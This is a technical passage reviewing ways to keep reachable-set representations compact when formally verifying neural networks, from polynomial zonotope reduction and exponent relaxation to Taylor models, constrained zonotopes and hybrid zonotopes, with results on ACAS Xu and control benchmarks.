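Linear layers also add generators if their weights are uncertain, because multiplying a set of weights by a set of inputs creates products of factors. *Formally Verifying Analog Neural Networks Under Process Variations Using Polynomial Zonotopes* (2026) uses polynomial zonotopes for networks built as analog circuits, where manufacturing differences change the computation from one chip to the next.

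### Enclosing the shortest generators

Kochdumper and Althoff build their reduction on the methods for ordinary zonotopes:

1. Sort all generators, dependent and independent, by Euclidean length, and take the shortest as the surplus.
2. Enclose the surplus generators in an ordinary zonotope by giving each monomial its own factor.
3. Reduce that zonotope to n generators, where n is the dimension.
4. Add the result to the set as independent generators. The kept generators retain their exponents.

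The third step uses Girard's method, but any reduction method for ordinary zonotopes would work, including the one by Krsmanović and colleagues. Each step encloses the set it starts from, so the whole procedure is sound. The procedure limits the number of generators but not the size of the exponents. In practice, high powers usually belong to short generators, and the reduction tends to remove these generators first.

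The second step is where a polynomial zonotope loses most. Take the one-dimensional set

α − 0.9α³.

The two terms largely cancel, and the exact range is −0.406 to 0.406. If the reduction selects the shorter generator, 0.9, and replaces α³ with a new factor, the range becomes −1.9 to 1.9, nearly five times as wide. The third step adds no error in this one-dimensional example, so a better zonotope method would not have helped.

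### Turning independent generators into dependent ones

Each reduction moves part of the set from the dependent generators to the independent ones, and the activation errors add more independent generators. Eventually the set behaves much like an ordinary zonotope, which makes the next quadratic step loose.

Kochdumper and Althoff give an example with the system x′ = −x + x², where x starts in [−1, 1]. Without the error terms, the set after one time unit is 0.368α + 0.632α², with the range [−0.054, 1]. An ordinary zonotope has to replace α² with 0.5 + 0.5β, which widens the range to [−0.368, 1].

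The restructure operation reduces the independent generators to n and then gives each of these a new dependent factor with exponent 1, so that later squares and products of these factors keep their relations. Only the reduction step enlarges the set. The algorithm restructures when the ratio between the volumes of the interval hulls of the independent and dependent parts exceeds a threshold. A very low threshold can make the result less accurate, because every restructuring adds reduction error.

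In the network above, restructuring after the second layer would turn 14 dependent and 1,625 independent generators into 64 dependent ones. The next quadratic step would produce 2,144 generators before merging and adding errors, the same number as from 14 dependent and 50 independent ones. However, the exponent matrix would need a row for each of 52 factors instead of 2. Kochdumper and Althoff therefore also cap the number of factors.

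On a drivetrain model with 11 state variables, their complete algorithm, using polynomial zonotopes, proved the required property in 15 seconds without splitting the set. Ordinary zonotopes needed splitting and took 221 seconds. On a smaller oscillator, polynomial zonotopes were slower (16.5 seconds against 9.3) but were the only sets tight enough to complete the proof without splitting. The tests don't isolate the effect of restructuring, and neither system contains a neural network.

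### Relaxing exponents before a reduction

The reduction of α − 0.9α³ went wrong because the enclosure treated α³ as unrelated to α. Yet for α between −1 and 1, the two never differ by more than 0.385. Ladner and Althoff (2024), in *Exponent Relaxation of Polynomial Zonotopes and Its Applications*, use this to prepare a set for reduction:

1. Find two dependent generators g_i and g_j whose monomials differ only in the exponent of one factor, say a for g_i and b for g_j.
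2. Compute ξ, the largest value of |x^a − x^b| for x between −1 and 1.
3. Replace the monomial of g_i with that of g_j. The two generators now have the same monomial, so merge them into g_i + g_j.
4. Add the independent generator ξg_i to cover the error.

The other factors in the monomial have absolute values of at most 1, so multiplying by them cannot make the error larger than ξ. In the example, relaxing α³ to α gives 0.1α + 0.346β. This ranges from −0.446 to 0.446, which is close to the exact range.

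One independent generator replaces one dependent generator, so the number of generators stays the same. The benefit comes in the subsequent reduction, because generators that point in opposite directions have already cancelled as vectors and what remains is usually short.

Ladner and Althoff illustrate this with a two-dimensional set that has the centre (2, 2), the generator (1, 2) with the monomial α_1α_2⁴, and the generator (−1, 3) with α_1α_2². Lowering the exponent 4 to 2 gives ξ = 0.25 and the new generators (0, 5) and (0.25, 0.5). The area of the enclosing zonotope falls from 20 to 5. Its range in the first coordinate shrinks from [0, 4] to [1.75, 2.25], which is exact. Its range in the second coordinate grows from [−3, 7] to [−3.5, 7.5], because the entries 2 and 3 have the same sign and do not cancel.

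So relaxation can shrink or enlarge the enclosure in each coordinate. If the entry of g_i has the opposite sign to that of g_j and is no larger in magnitude, relaxing reduces the enclosure's radius by 2 − ξ times the entry's magnitude. If the signs agree, it increases the radius by ξ times that magnitude. With ξ = 0.25, the reduction is seven times the increase for an entry of the same magnitude. Ladner and Althoff mention preferring generators that face in opposite directions as a possible improvement.

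The error ξ also depends on the exponents. Lowering an exponent from 3 to 1 gives an error of 0.385, from 5 to 3 gives 0.186, and from 11 to 9 gives only 0.074. The method pairs odd exponents with odd and even with even, because mixing them makes the error too large to be useful. For example, α and α² differ by 2 at α = −1.

If all exponents in the monomial are even, the error has only one sign, so a generator half as long is enough. For instance, α⁴ − α² lies between −0.25 and 0, so the verifier should move the centre by −0.125g_i and add the generator 0.125g_i. The theorem in the paper moves the centre by +0.125g_i, which is correct for raising an exponent, but the algorithm lowers it. For the curve (α⁴, α²), the published formula would leave out the point (0.25, 0.5), so an implementation has to reverse the sign to be sound.

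To reduce a whole set, the algorithm builds a graph with a node for each dependent generator and an arrow from each node to every generator it could relax to. It keeps only the arrow with the smallest ξ from each node. Exponents decrease along every arrow, so the graph has no cycles and the algorithm can merge generators one after another along the arrows. It never lowers an exponent below a threshold η. Building the graph requires comparing all pairs of generators, about a million pairs for 1,000 generators and 10^12 for a million.

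Ordinary zonotopes and unrelaxed polynomial zonotopes both failed to prove robustness for one image of a handwritten digit with a perturbation of 0.075 per pixel. Recursively splitting the polynomial output set produced a proof in 23.22 seconds, while relaxation produced one in 0.27 seconds without splitting. The verifier had first shrunk the network by merging neurons. A single image is little evidence of how often relaxation turns a failed verification into a proof.

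Ladner and Althoff ran a broader test on random networks, with 50 repetitions for each size. They reduced every output set with and without relaxation and compared the results. In the table, a value below 1 means relaxation made the enclosure tighter. The last column compares the relaxed set with an unrelaxed set that the program split recursively before measuring.

| Neurons per layer | Zonotope area | Box volume | Extent in random directions | Zonotope area against splitting |
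|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid, 2-10-2 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.83 | 3.14 |
| Sigmoid, 10-50-50-50-10 | 0.26 | 0.0009 | 0.51 | 0.29 |
| ReLU, 2-10-2 | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.57 | 4.96 |
| ReLU, 10-50-50-50-10 | 0.19 | 0.0004 | 0.42 | 2.85 |

The differences in box volume look large because the larger networks have ten outputs. In ten dimensions, a volume ratio of 0.0009 corresponds to a box about half as wide in each dimension. Splitting usually gave tighter results than relaxation, as expected, but relaxation gave tighter results on the largest sigmoid network.

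### Choosing the degree for each layer

A verifier can also avoid much of the growth by using quadratic approximations only where they help most. In tests on the ACAS Xu networks, Kochdumper and colleagues used them in the first two hidden layers and linear approximations in the other four. If every neuron is unstable, the second layer ends with 125 dependent generators after merging and 2,375 independent ones. The remaining layers add 50 each, for a total of 2,700 generators. A third quadratic layer would have raised the number of independent generators to about 3.1 million.

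Kochdumper and colleagues' verifier, which also splits the input set, solved five ACAS Xu problems in 0.16 to 0.43 seconds each. It was faster than every tool from the 2021 and 2022 verification competitions on one problem, and several times slower than the best of them on three. The researchers did not run the same problems with lines alone, so it is unclear how much the two quadratic layers contributed. They left the automatic choice of layers to future work.

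*Automatic Abstraction Refinement in Neural Network Verification using Sensitivity Analysis* (Ladner and Althoff, 2023) describes a verifier that first approximates every activation function with a line. If the proof fails, it raises the degree of the approximating polynomials in one layer and tries again. To pick the layer, it multiplies each neuron's approximation error by the neuron's sensitivity, which measures how strongly a small change in the neuron's input affects the network's output. It computes the sensitivities by backpropagation at a random point of the input set. The verifier raises the degree for all neurons in the chosen layer because the highest degree in a layer determines how many generators the layer produces.

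The first pass, which uses only lines, also provides bounds that can be tighter than those from later passes. Higher degrees create more monomials that share factors, which loosens the zonotope enclosure's bounds on neurons. For example, the enclosure bounds α_1 − α_1α_2² between −2 and 2, but the true range is −1 to 1. The verifier therefore stores the bounds from every earlier pass and uses the tightest ones.

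Approximating with a polynomial of degree o turns h generators into roughly h^o. To stay below a cap, the verifier reduces the number of generators before each layer to the o-th root of the cap. The main experiment used a cap of one million, which allows 1,000 generators before a quadratic layer, 100 before a cubic one, 32 at degree 4 and 16 at degree 5. In a layer of 50 neurons, 100 generators is only order 2, and 32 and 16 are both below the 50 that a full box needs. A higher degree lowers the abstraction error but forces a harsher reduction. In the experiment, the refinements continued until the 15th pass or until reduction made the set explode.

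Ladner and Althoff compared several ways of choosing the layer on random sigmoid networks. With three to eight activation layers, choosing by error times sensitivity gave the smallest output set in 52 of 60 cases. With two activation layers, it did so in only one of ten cases, compared with five for random choice. The approach was up to a thousand times as fast as raising the degree of every neuron in each pass without reusing bounds.

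They also took ten digit images for which lines were enough and enlarged the perturbation until the proof failed. With refinement, the verifier proved robustness again, in 48 seconds on average. They tested no larger perturbations, so the results do not show how large a perturbation refinement could handle. On a neural controller for a quadrotor, lines alone gave no proof after 15 seconds. Raising the degree in the first activation layer produced a proof in 296 seconds.

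### Taylor models

Ladner and Althoff knew of only one other tool that had verified the quadrotor, POLAR, which took 1,533 seconds. POLAR uses Taylor models, which consist of a polynomial and an interval, called the remainder, for each coordinate. It limits the size of a Taylor model by limiting the polynomial's degree. If the limit is 4, it replaces the last term of 0.5α + 0.1α⁵ with the interval from −0.1 to 0.1. With this limit and two inputs, each polynomial has at most 14 non-constant monomials, however deep the network is.

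This is a form of order reduction that selects surplus terms by degree instead of length and always encloses them in a box. Kochdumper and Althoff prove that a polynomial zonotope can exactly represent any set given by a Taylor model, with the remainder as independent generators along the coordinate axes. In the next linear layer, a polynomial zonotope multiplies these generators by the weights, whereas a standard Taylor model encloses the transformed remainder in a new box and so is subject to the wrapping effect.

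*POLAR* (Huang, Fan and colleagues, 2021) identifies the rapid growth of the remainder as a main weakness of earlier Taylor-model verifiers and counters it with symbolic remainders. At each linear layer, the verifier stores an interval together with the matrix that acts on it instead of multiplying them out. According to *POLAR-Express* (2023), this requires two extra arrays and two inner loops over the earlier layers. The work therefore grows with the square of the depth, as it does for a zonotope without a cap.

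POLAR handles ReLU neurons with Bernstein polynomials, which approximate a function from its values at evenly spaced points. For inputs between −1 and 1, the degree-2 formula in POLAR-Express gives the same parabola and the same error, 0.125, as the formula by Kochdumper and colleagues. Any advantage of one tool over the other on such a neuron must therefore come from how it propagates the errors.

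Kochdumper and colleagues report that POLAR and Verisig 2.0, another Taylor-model tool, still suffer from rapid remainder growth. Symbolic remainders are meant to limit this growth, but the algorithm in POLAR-Express replaces them with a plain interval at the end of the network. In a control loop, this boxing would happen every time the controller acts.

Kochdumper and colleagues report that verifying an adaptive cruise control with a tanh network took 2 seconds with polynomial zonotopes, 312 with POLAR and 1,512 with Verisig 2.0. They took the other tools' times from earlier publications, so part of the difference may come from different computers. On one small tanh benchmark, POLAR finished in 3 seconds, while polynomial zonotopes failed.

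A more recent format limits both the degree and the number of generators. *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems* (2026) combines dependent generators up to a total degree D, a pool of P independent generators, and a box for the remaining errors. With four factors and D = 4, the dependent part has at most 69 monomials, so the set uses a fixed amount of memory however long the system runs. After each linear map, the verifier has to move the slanted box into the pool or enclose it in a new box.

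## Reducing sets with constraints and binary variables

A polynomial zonotope follows an activation function more closely because the set is curved. A verifier can also tighten a set by keeping the generators linear and restricting the allowed combinations of factor values. It must then store constraints as well as generators, and both lists grow with the network.

### Zonotopes with restricted factors

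A constrained zonotope is the set of all points

c + β_1 g_1 + … + β_h g_h, with every β_i between −1 and 1 and Aβ = b.

Each row of A, with the matching entry of b, gives one linear equation that the factors must satisfy. *Constrained zonotopes* (Scott, Raimondo and colleagues, 2016) introduced the format for estimating the state of a physical system and detecting faults in it. An ordinary zonotope is always symmetric about its centre. The equations remove this limitation, so a constrained zonotope can represent any bounded convex polytope.

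A star set also has a centre and generators, but it restricts the factors with linear inequalities. The two formats can represent the same bounded sets, because an extra factor can turn an inequality into an equation. *Set operations and order reductions for constrained zonotopes* (Raghuraman and Koeln, 2020) gives an example that starts with a two-dimensional zonotope centred at the origin, with generators (1, 0) and (1, 2), and keeps only the points (x, y) with 3x + y ≤ 3.

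In terms of the factors, 3x + y equals 3β_1 + 5β_2, which runs from −8 to 8. After the cut it should run from −8 to 3. The equation

3β_1 + 5β_2 + 5.5β_3 = −2.5

achieves this. As the new factor β_3 goes from −1 to 1, the first two terms go from 3 down to −8. The generator of β_3 is (0, 0), since this factor only takes up the slack in the inequality. Each such cut adds one generator and one constraint.

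### The triangle around a ReLU

The smallest convex set that contains the graph of an unstable ReLU neuron is a triangle. If the input x lies between l and u, the output y satisfies

y ≥ 0, y ≥ x, and y ≤ u(x − l)/(u − l).

A verifier that uses star sets adds one variable for y and these three inequalities. One that uses constrained zonotopes can start from the usual zonotope enclosure, which already has the triangle's upper edge, and cut it along the two lower edges. This adds three generators and two constraints per neuron. The triangle's area is −ul/2, half that of the zonotope's band.

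Suppose x lies between −1 and 3, and two hidden neurons compute y_1 = ReLU(x) and y_2 = ReLU(x + 1). The second neuron is stable, so y_2 = x + 1. A neuron in the next layer receives y_2 − y_1 − 1, which equals x − y_1. The true range of this input is −1 to 0, so the neuron is inactive. The zonotope enclosure gives a range of −1 to 0.75, so the neuron is treated as unstable and adds another error generator. The triangle relaxation includes the inequality y_1 ≥ x, which gives the input an upper bound of exactly 0, so the neuron needs no generator.

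The triangle does not always give a tighter bound than the zonotope's band, because the two have the same upper edge. For the earlier network that adds x_1 + x_2 to the ReLU of x_1 − x_2, both enclosures give an upper bound of 2.5, while the true maximum is 2.

### Why bounds need linear programs

The bounds of an ordinary zonotope come from setting each factor to 1 or −1 separately, but constraints may rule out the resulting combination. In the cut example, x = β_1 + β_2 would reach 2 if both factors were 1, but 3β_1 + 5β_2 would then be 8, which the constraint rules out. The true maximum of x is 1, at β_1 = 1 and β_2 = 0. To find it, the verifier has to solve a linear program, which maximises a linear function subject to linear constraints.

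These linear programs grow with depth because each layer's constraints remain in the set. In an ACAS Xu network where every neuron is unstable, the star set that enters the sixth hidden layer has 5 + 250 = 255 variables and 750 triangle inequalities. The verifier must solve two linear programs of this size for each of the layer's 50 neurons.

Scott and colleagues' interval method, which Raghuraman and Koeln reproduce, is an alternative that takes less computation. It goes through the constraints one at a time and uses each to narrow the range of every factor in it, given the ranges of the other factors. With n_c constraints and n_g generators, this takes O(n_c n_g²) time. The bounds are sound but can be loose. In the example, the method narrows none of the three ranges, so the bound on x stays at 2.

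### Deleting constraints and deleting generators

A verifier can always delete a constraint soundly. Every combination of factors that satisfied all the constraints still satisfies the remaining ones, so the new set contains the old one. Deleting the only constraint in the example gives back the original zonotope.

Deleting a generator, by contrast, fixes its factor at 0, which can only remove points from the set. In a constrained zonotope, this can be unsafe even if the generator is all zeros. If the verifier deletes β_3 from the example, the constraint becomes 3β_1 + 5β_2 = −2.5, and only the line segment where 3x + y = −2.5 remains. The removal of zero columns described earlier is therefore safe only if the factor also has a coefficient of zero in every constraint.

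### Eliminating a constraint together with a generator

Deleting constraints alone leaves the number of generators unchanged and discards all the information in those constraints. Zhang and Xu (2022), in *Reachability Analysis and Safety Verification of Neural Feedback Systems via Hybrid Zonotopes*, describe a procedure from Scott and colleagues that removes one of each:

1. Pick a constraint and a factor β_i that has a non-zero coefficient in it.
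2. Solve the constraint for β_i.
3. Substitute the result for β_i in the set and in all other constraints.
4. Delete the constraint and β_i.

The substitution is exact, and the new set still satisfies the deleted constraint. However, β_i is no longer limited to [−1, 1], because the expression that replaced it may fall outside this range. The new set therefore contains the old one, so the procedure is sound.

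In the example, solving for β_2 gives β_2 = −0.5 − 0.6β_1 − 1.1β_3. The points of the new set are

x = −0.5 + 0.4β_1 − 1.1β_3,
y = −1 − 1.2β_1 − 2.2β_3.

This is an ordinary zonotope with two generators. The table compares it with the results of eliminating the other factors.

| Factor eliminated | Range of x | Range of y | Largest 3x + y | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −2 to 1 | −2 to 2 | 3 | 6.33 |
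| β_1 | −3.33 to 1.67 | −2 to 2 | 3 | 14.67 |
| β_2 | −2 to 1 | −4.4 to 2.4 | 3 | 8.80 |
| β_3 | −2 to 2 | −2 to 2 | 8 | 8.00 |

Eliminating β_1 or β_2 preserves the cut but extends the set elsewhere. Eliminating β_3 removes the cut, because the limit on β_3 enforced it. This gives the smallest area of the three choices, but would be the worst for a proof that depends on 3x + y ≤ 3.

Eliminating a factor is exact if the constraint already keeps that factor between −1 and 1. For instance, if β_1 = 0.5β_2 + 0.4β_3, then |β_1| is at most 0.9, so the limits on β_1 are redundant. The interval method can detect such cases. When no exact elimination exists, Zhang and Xu choose the constraint and factor whose removal causes the smallest Hausdorff error.

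### Reducing the generators that remain

Raghuraman and Koeln measure the order of a constrained zonotope by (n_g − n_c)/n, where n_g is the number of generators, n_c the number of constraints and n the dimension. Eliminating a constraint also removes one generator, so the order does not change. To lower it, the verifier also has to reduce the number of generators separately.

*Ellipsotopes* notes that sets with constraints need different reduction strategies from plain zonotopes. Boxing some generators in the usual way would ignore their coefficients in the constraints. Scott and colleagues solve this by treating each constraint as an extra coordinate. The verifier stacks G on top of A and uses the centre (c, −b), which gives an ordinary zonotope in n + n_c dimensions. A point z belongs to the constrained zonotope exactly when (z, 0) belongs to this lifted zonotope.

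Any sound reduction of the lifted zonotope is therefore sound for the original set. The verifier can use boxing, PCA or absorption, which Krsmanović and colleagues compare, and then turn the extra coordinates back into constraints. The new generators also loosen the constraints, since each equation now only has to hold up to an error term. Zhang and Xu use only the lossless merging of parallel generators at this stage. To merge, two generators must be parallel in the lifted space, so (1, 0) and (2, 0) can merge if their coefficients in a constraint are 1 and 2, but not if they are 1 and 0.

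A full box in the lifted space needs up to n + n_c generators. In the constrained-zonotope format, the set that enters the sixth hidden layer of the ACAS Xu network has 5 + 3·250 = 755 generators and 500 constraints. A box would need up to 550 generators, so the verifier would have to box 551 generators to remove one. If it first eliminates all 500 constraints, 255 generators remain and a box needs only 50. But eliminating the two slack factors of every neuron removes the lower edges of all the triangles and leaves an ordinary zonotope.

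### Representing a ReLU network exactly

The triangle is the tightest convex enclosure of a single ReLU, so any tighter enclosure must be nonconvex. A hybrid zonotope adds binary factors, which are either −1 or 1. Each combination of binary values gives one constrained zonotope, which is empty if the values contradict the constraints. The hybrid zonotope is the union of up to 2^(n_b) nonempty constrained zonotopes, where n_b is the number of binary factors.

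*Hybrid Zonotopes Exactly Represent ReLU Neural Networks* (Ortiz, Vellucci and colleagues, 2023) builds the graph of a ReLU as the intersection of two parallelograms in the x-y plane. The first is fixed and contains only points with y ≥ 0 and y ≥ x. A binary factor moves the second between two positions. In one position, all its points have y ≤ 0, so the intersection is the flat part of the graph, where y = 0. In the other, they all have y ≤ x, so the intersection is the sloping part, where y = x.

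Each parallelogram has two generators, and the intersection requires the two coordinates to match. A third constraint ties x to the output of the previous layer. Each neuron therefore adds

- 4 continuous generators,
- 1 binary generator,
- 3 constraints.

*zonoLAB* (2023), a MATLAB toolbox for these sets, uses the same counts and adds the input set's generators. For an ACAS Xu network, this gives 1,205 continuous generators, 300 binary generators and 900 constraints, whereas an ordinary zonotope has at most 305 generators.

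An earlier construction by Zhang and Xu produces sets that grow much faster. For each unstable neuron, it cuts the set into an active and an inactive part, processes both, and forms their union. The union contains the generators of both parts, so the total can double or more at every neuron. In the worst case, the number of binary generators grows on the order of 2^N − 1 for N neurons, and the number of continuous generators on the order of 4^N − 1. For 10 neurons, that is about 1,000 binary and 1 million continuous generators, while the construction by Ortiz and colleagues adds 10 and 40.

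Although the set grows only linearly, the time to analyse it can, in the worst case, grow exponentially with the number of binary factors. This is because each bound requires solving a mixed-integer linear program, in which the solver also has to choose the values of those factors. *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT* (2024), which describes a verifier that supports hybrid zonotopes, reports that hybrid zonotopes scale only to small networks for now. In one of their tests, Ortiz and colleagues used a network with only 10 hidden neurons to distinguish handwritten ones from sevens. Its hybrid zonotope had 824 continuous generators, 784 of them from the pixels, and 10 binary generators.

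Control loops add binary factors at every time step. According to Ortiz and colleagues, a controller with 100 neurons and a four-dimensional state adds 2,000 continuous generators, 500 binary generators and 1,520 constraints over five steps. In *Reachability Analysis Using Hybrid Zonotopes and Functional Decomposition*, Siefert, Bird and colleagues (2023) also obtain linear growth over time for nonlinear systems by replacing functions such as the sine with linear pieces.

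### Removing binary factors without changing the set

Many combinations of binary values are usually impossible. For a network with 40 hidden neurons and two inputs, Ortiz and colleagues found that only 829 of the 2^40 (about 1.1 trillion) combinations satisfied the constraints. Each corresponds to a pattern of active and inactive neurons that some input produces. For a controller with 12 neurons, 32 of 4,096 combinations were possible. Over five time steps from a small set of starting states, the same controller produced 60 binary factors but only 8 possible combinations of their values.

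*Hybrid zonotopes* (2021) uses a list of the possible combinations to remove redundant factors. If a factor has the same value in all of them, the verifier can add its generator, with the right sign, to the centre. If two factors are always equal, it can add their generators and keep one factor. More generally, it can remove any factor that is a linear combination of the others. Removing these factors preserves the set and its possible combinations. It does not reduce the number of pieces, but the solver has fewer factors to handle.

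Representing 829 different combinations requires at least 10 binary factors, since nine factors have only 512 combinations. Removing linearly dependent factors may leave more than 10, and the verifier first has to find all the possible combinations, which can take a long time.

*Sharp Hybrid Zonotopes* (Glunt, Robbins and colleagues, 2025) computes the set of inputs for which a network with 20 hidden neurons returns at least 0.5. Removing redundancy reduced the set's representation from 83 continuous generators, 20 binary generators and 71 constraints to 21, 5 and 14, respectively, without changing the set.

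### Relaxing binary factors

To remove more binary factors, the verifier has to enlarge the set. Deleting a binary generator is unsound because it fixes the factor at 0, a value the factor can never have. The verifier can instead let the factor take every value between −1 and 1. The set still contains all its old points, since −1 and 1 remain allowed. The binary generator becomes a continuous one, so the number of generators stays the same, but the bounds become easier to compute. If the verifier relaxes all the binary factors, the set becomes a constrained zonotope, and the verifier can compute its bounds with linear programs alone.

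For a single ReLU, this relaxation turns the two line segments into the triangle. The triangle's size depends on the bounds used to build the representation. Ortiz and colleagues use one range, −a to a, wide enough for every neuron. The value of a does not affect the exact set, but it does affect the triangle, whose upper edge becomes y = (x + a)/2. At x = −1, the triangle allows outputs up to 1 if a = 3 and up to 14.5 if a = 30. A verifier that will relax factors should therefore compute tight bounds for each neuron first.

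Zhang and Xu argue that relaxing all the binary factors in their construction gives the convex hull, the smallest convex set that contains the original. Their proof relaxes one union at a time and relies on a published formula for unions of hybrid zonotopes. Glunt and colleagues later gave a counterexample in which relaxing the formula's result gives a set larger than the convex hull. Both sets in the counterexample are themselves unions, as happens after several neurons in Zhang and Xu's construction. Glunt and colleagues do not examine Zhang and Xu's theorem. Their result casts doubt on its proof, but the relaxation is sound either way.

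In the example with 20 hidden neurons, the direct relaxation was the entire input square and therefore useless. Glunt and colleagues obtained the exact convex hull by multiplying constraints together and replacing the products with new variables, but this took 2,047 generators and 1,792 constraints. Stopping after the first of five levels gave a set with an area only 3.2% larger than the hull's, using 1,123 generators and 504 constraints. Both of these tight convex enclosures needed many times more generators than the exact set, which had 26.

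### Measured effects of the reduction

Zhang and Xu's full reduction first relaxes a chosen number of binary factors, then merges parallel generators in the lifted space, and then eliminates constraints together with continuous generators. They tested it on one step of a four-dimensional vehicle model with a two-layer controller. The last column shows how much larger each set is than the exact one.

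| Method | Time | Excess size |
|---|---|---|
| Hybrid zonotope, exact | 0.062 s | 0 |
| Hybrid zonotope, reduced | 0.079 s | 0.08 |
| Several constrained zonotopes, exact | 0.110 s | 0 |
| Constrained zonotope, approximate | 0.047 s | 0.20 |

The reduction made the calculation slower. This test had only one time step, so there were no later steps for the smaller set to speed up. The approximate method with constrained zonotopes was faster but looser.

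A second test tracked a two-dimensional system for two steps without reduction. Computing the exact hybrid zonotope took 0.146 seconds, compared with 0.312 seconds for separate constrained zonotopes. A method based on linear bounds took 0.032 seconds but had an excess size of 3.34. Splitting the initial set lowered the excess to 0.23 but raised the time to 2.3 seconds. For this small network, computing the exact set was therefore faster than splitting and gave a tighter result.

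### Simplifying the network before building the set

Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2024), in *Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Control Systems with Tunable Accuracy and Efficiency*, reduce the set as they build it. At each layer, their method

1. computes exact bounds for every neuron, using two mixed-integer programs per neuron;
2. merges neurons with similar output ranges, up to a tolerance δ;
3. represents each remaining stable neuron by a single line segment, which needs no binary factor;
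4. represents each remaining unstable neuron either exactly or by its triangle.

The merging builds on Ladner and Althoff's method, but another mixed-integer program chooses the buckets. An unstable neuron gets a triangle if the smaller of |l| and u is at most γ times the larger, where γ is a second parameter. For l = −1 and u = 3, the ratio is 1/3, so the neuron keeps its binary factor if γ is below 1/3. With γ = 0, every unstable neuron stays exact, and with γ = 1, none does.

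This rule relaxes the neurons whose triangles are small for their width. Bounds of −0.1 and 3.9 give a triangle of area 0.195, while bounds of −2 and 2, which are equally far apart, give one of area 2. The rule does not use the neuron's weights in the next layer, so it may still relax a neuron that matters for the proof.

The main test uses γ = 0 and follows a ground robot for five steps under a controller with 100 neurons. In each layer, the tolerance is a fraction of the widest neuron range.

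| Tolerance δ | Neurons left at each step | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | not reported | 47.36 s |
| 0.04 | 4, 3, 7, 13, 9 | 62.78 s |
| 0.06 | 1, 5, 5, 10, 11 | 70.15 s |

Merging removed almost the entire network but increased the running time, although Zhang and colleagues state that a larger tolerance generally shortens the running time. They do not break the times down. Choosing the buckets may have taken more time than the smaller sets saved, and the looser sets may also have made later bounds harder to compute.

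Zhang and colleagues show tightness only in plots. With δ = 0, the sets match the exact ones, and they grow as δ increases. The enclosures from two other tools become more conservative with each step, while those from the tunable method do not. For sets computed backward from a target, the researchers used γ = 0.1 throughout and varied only δ, so the timings do not show the time saved by replacing binary factors with triangles.
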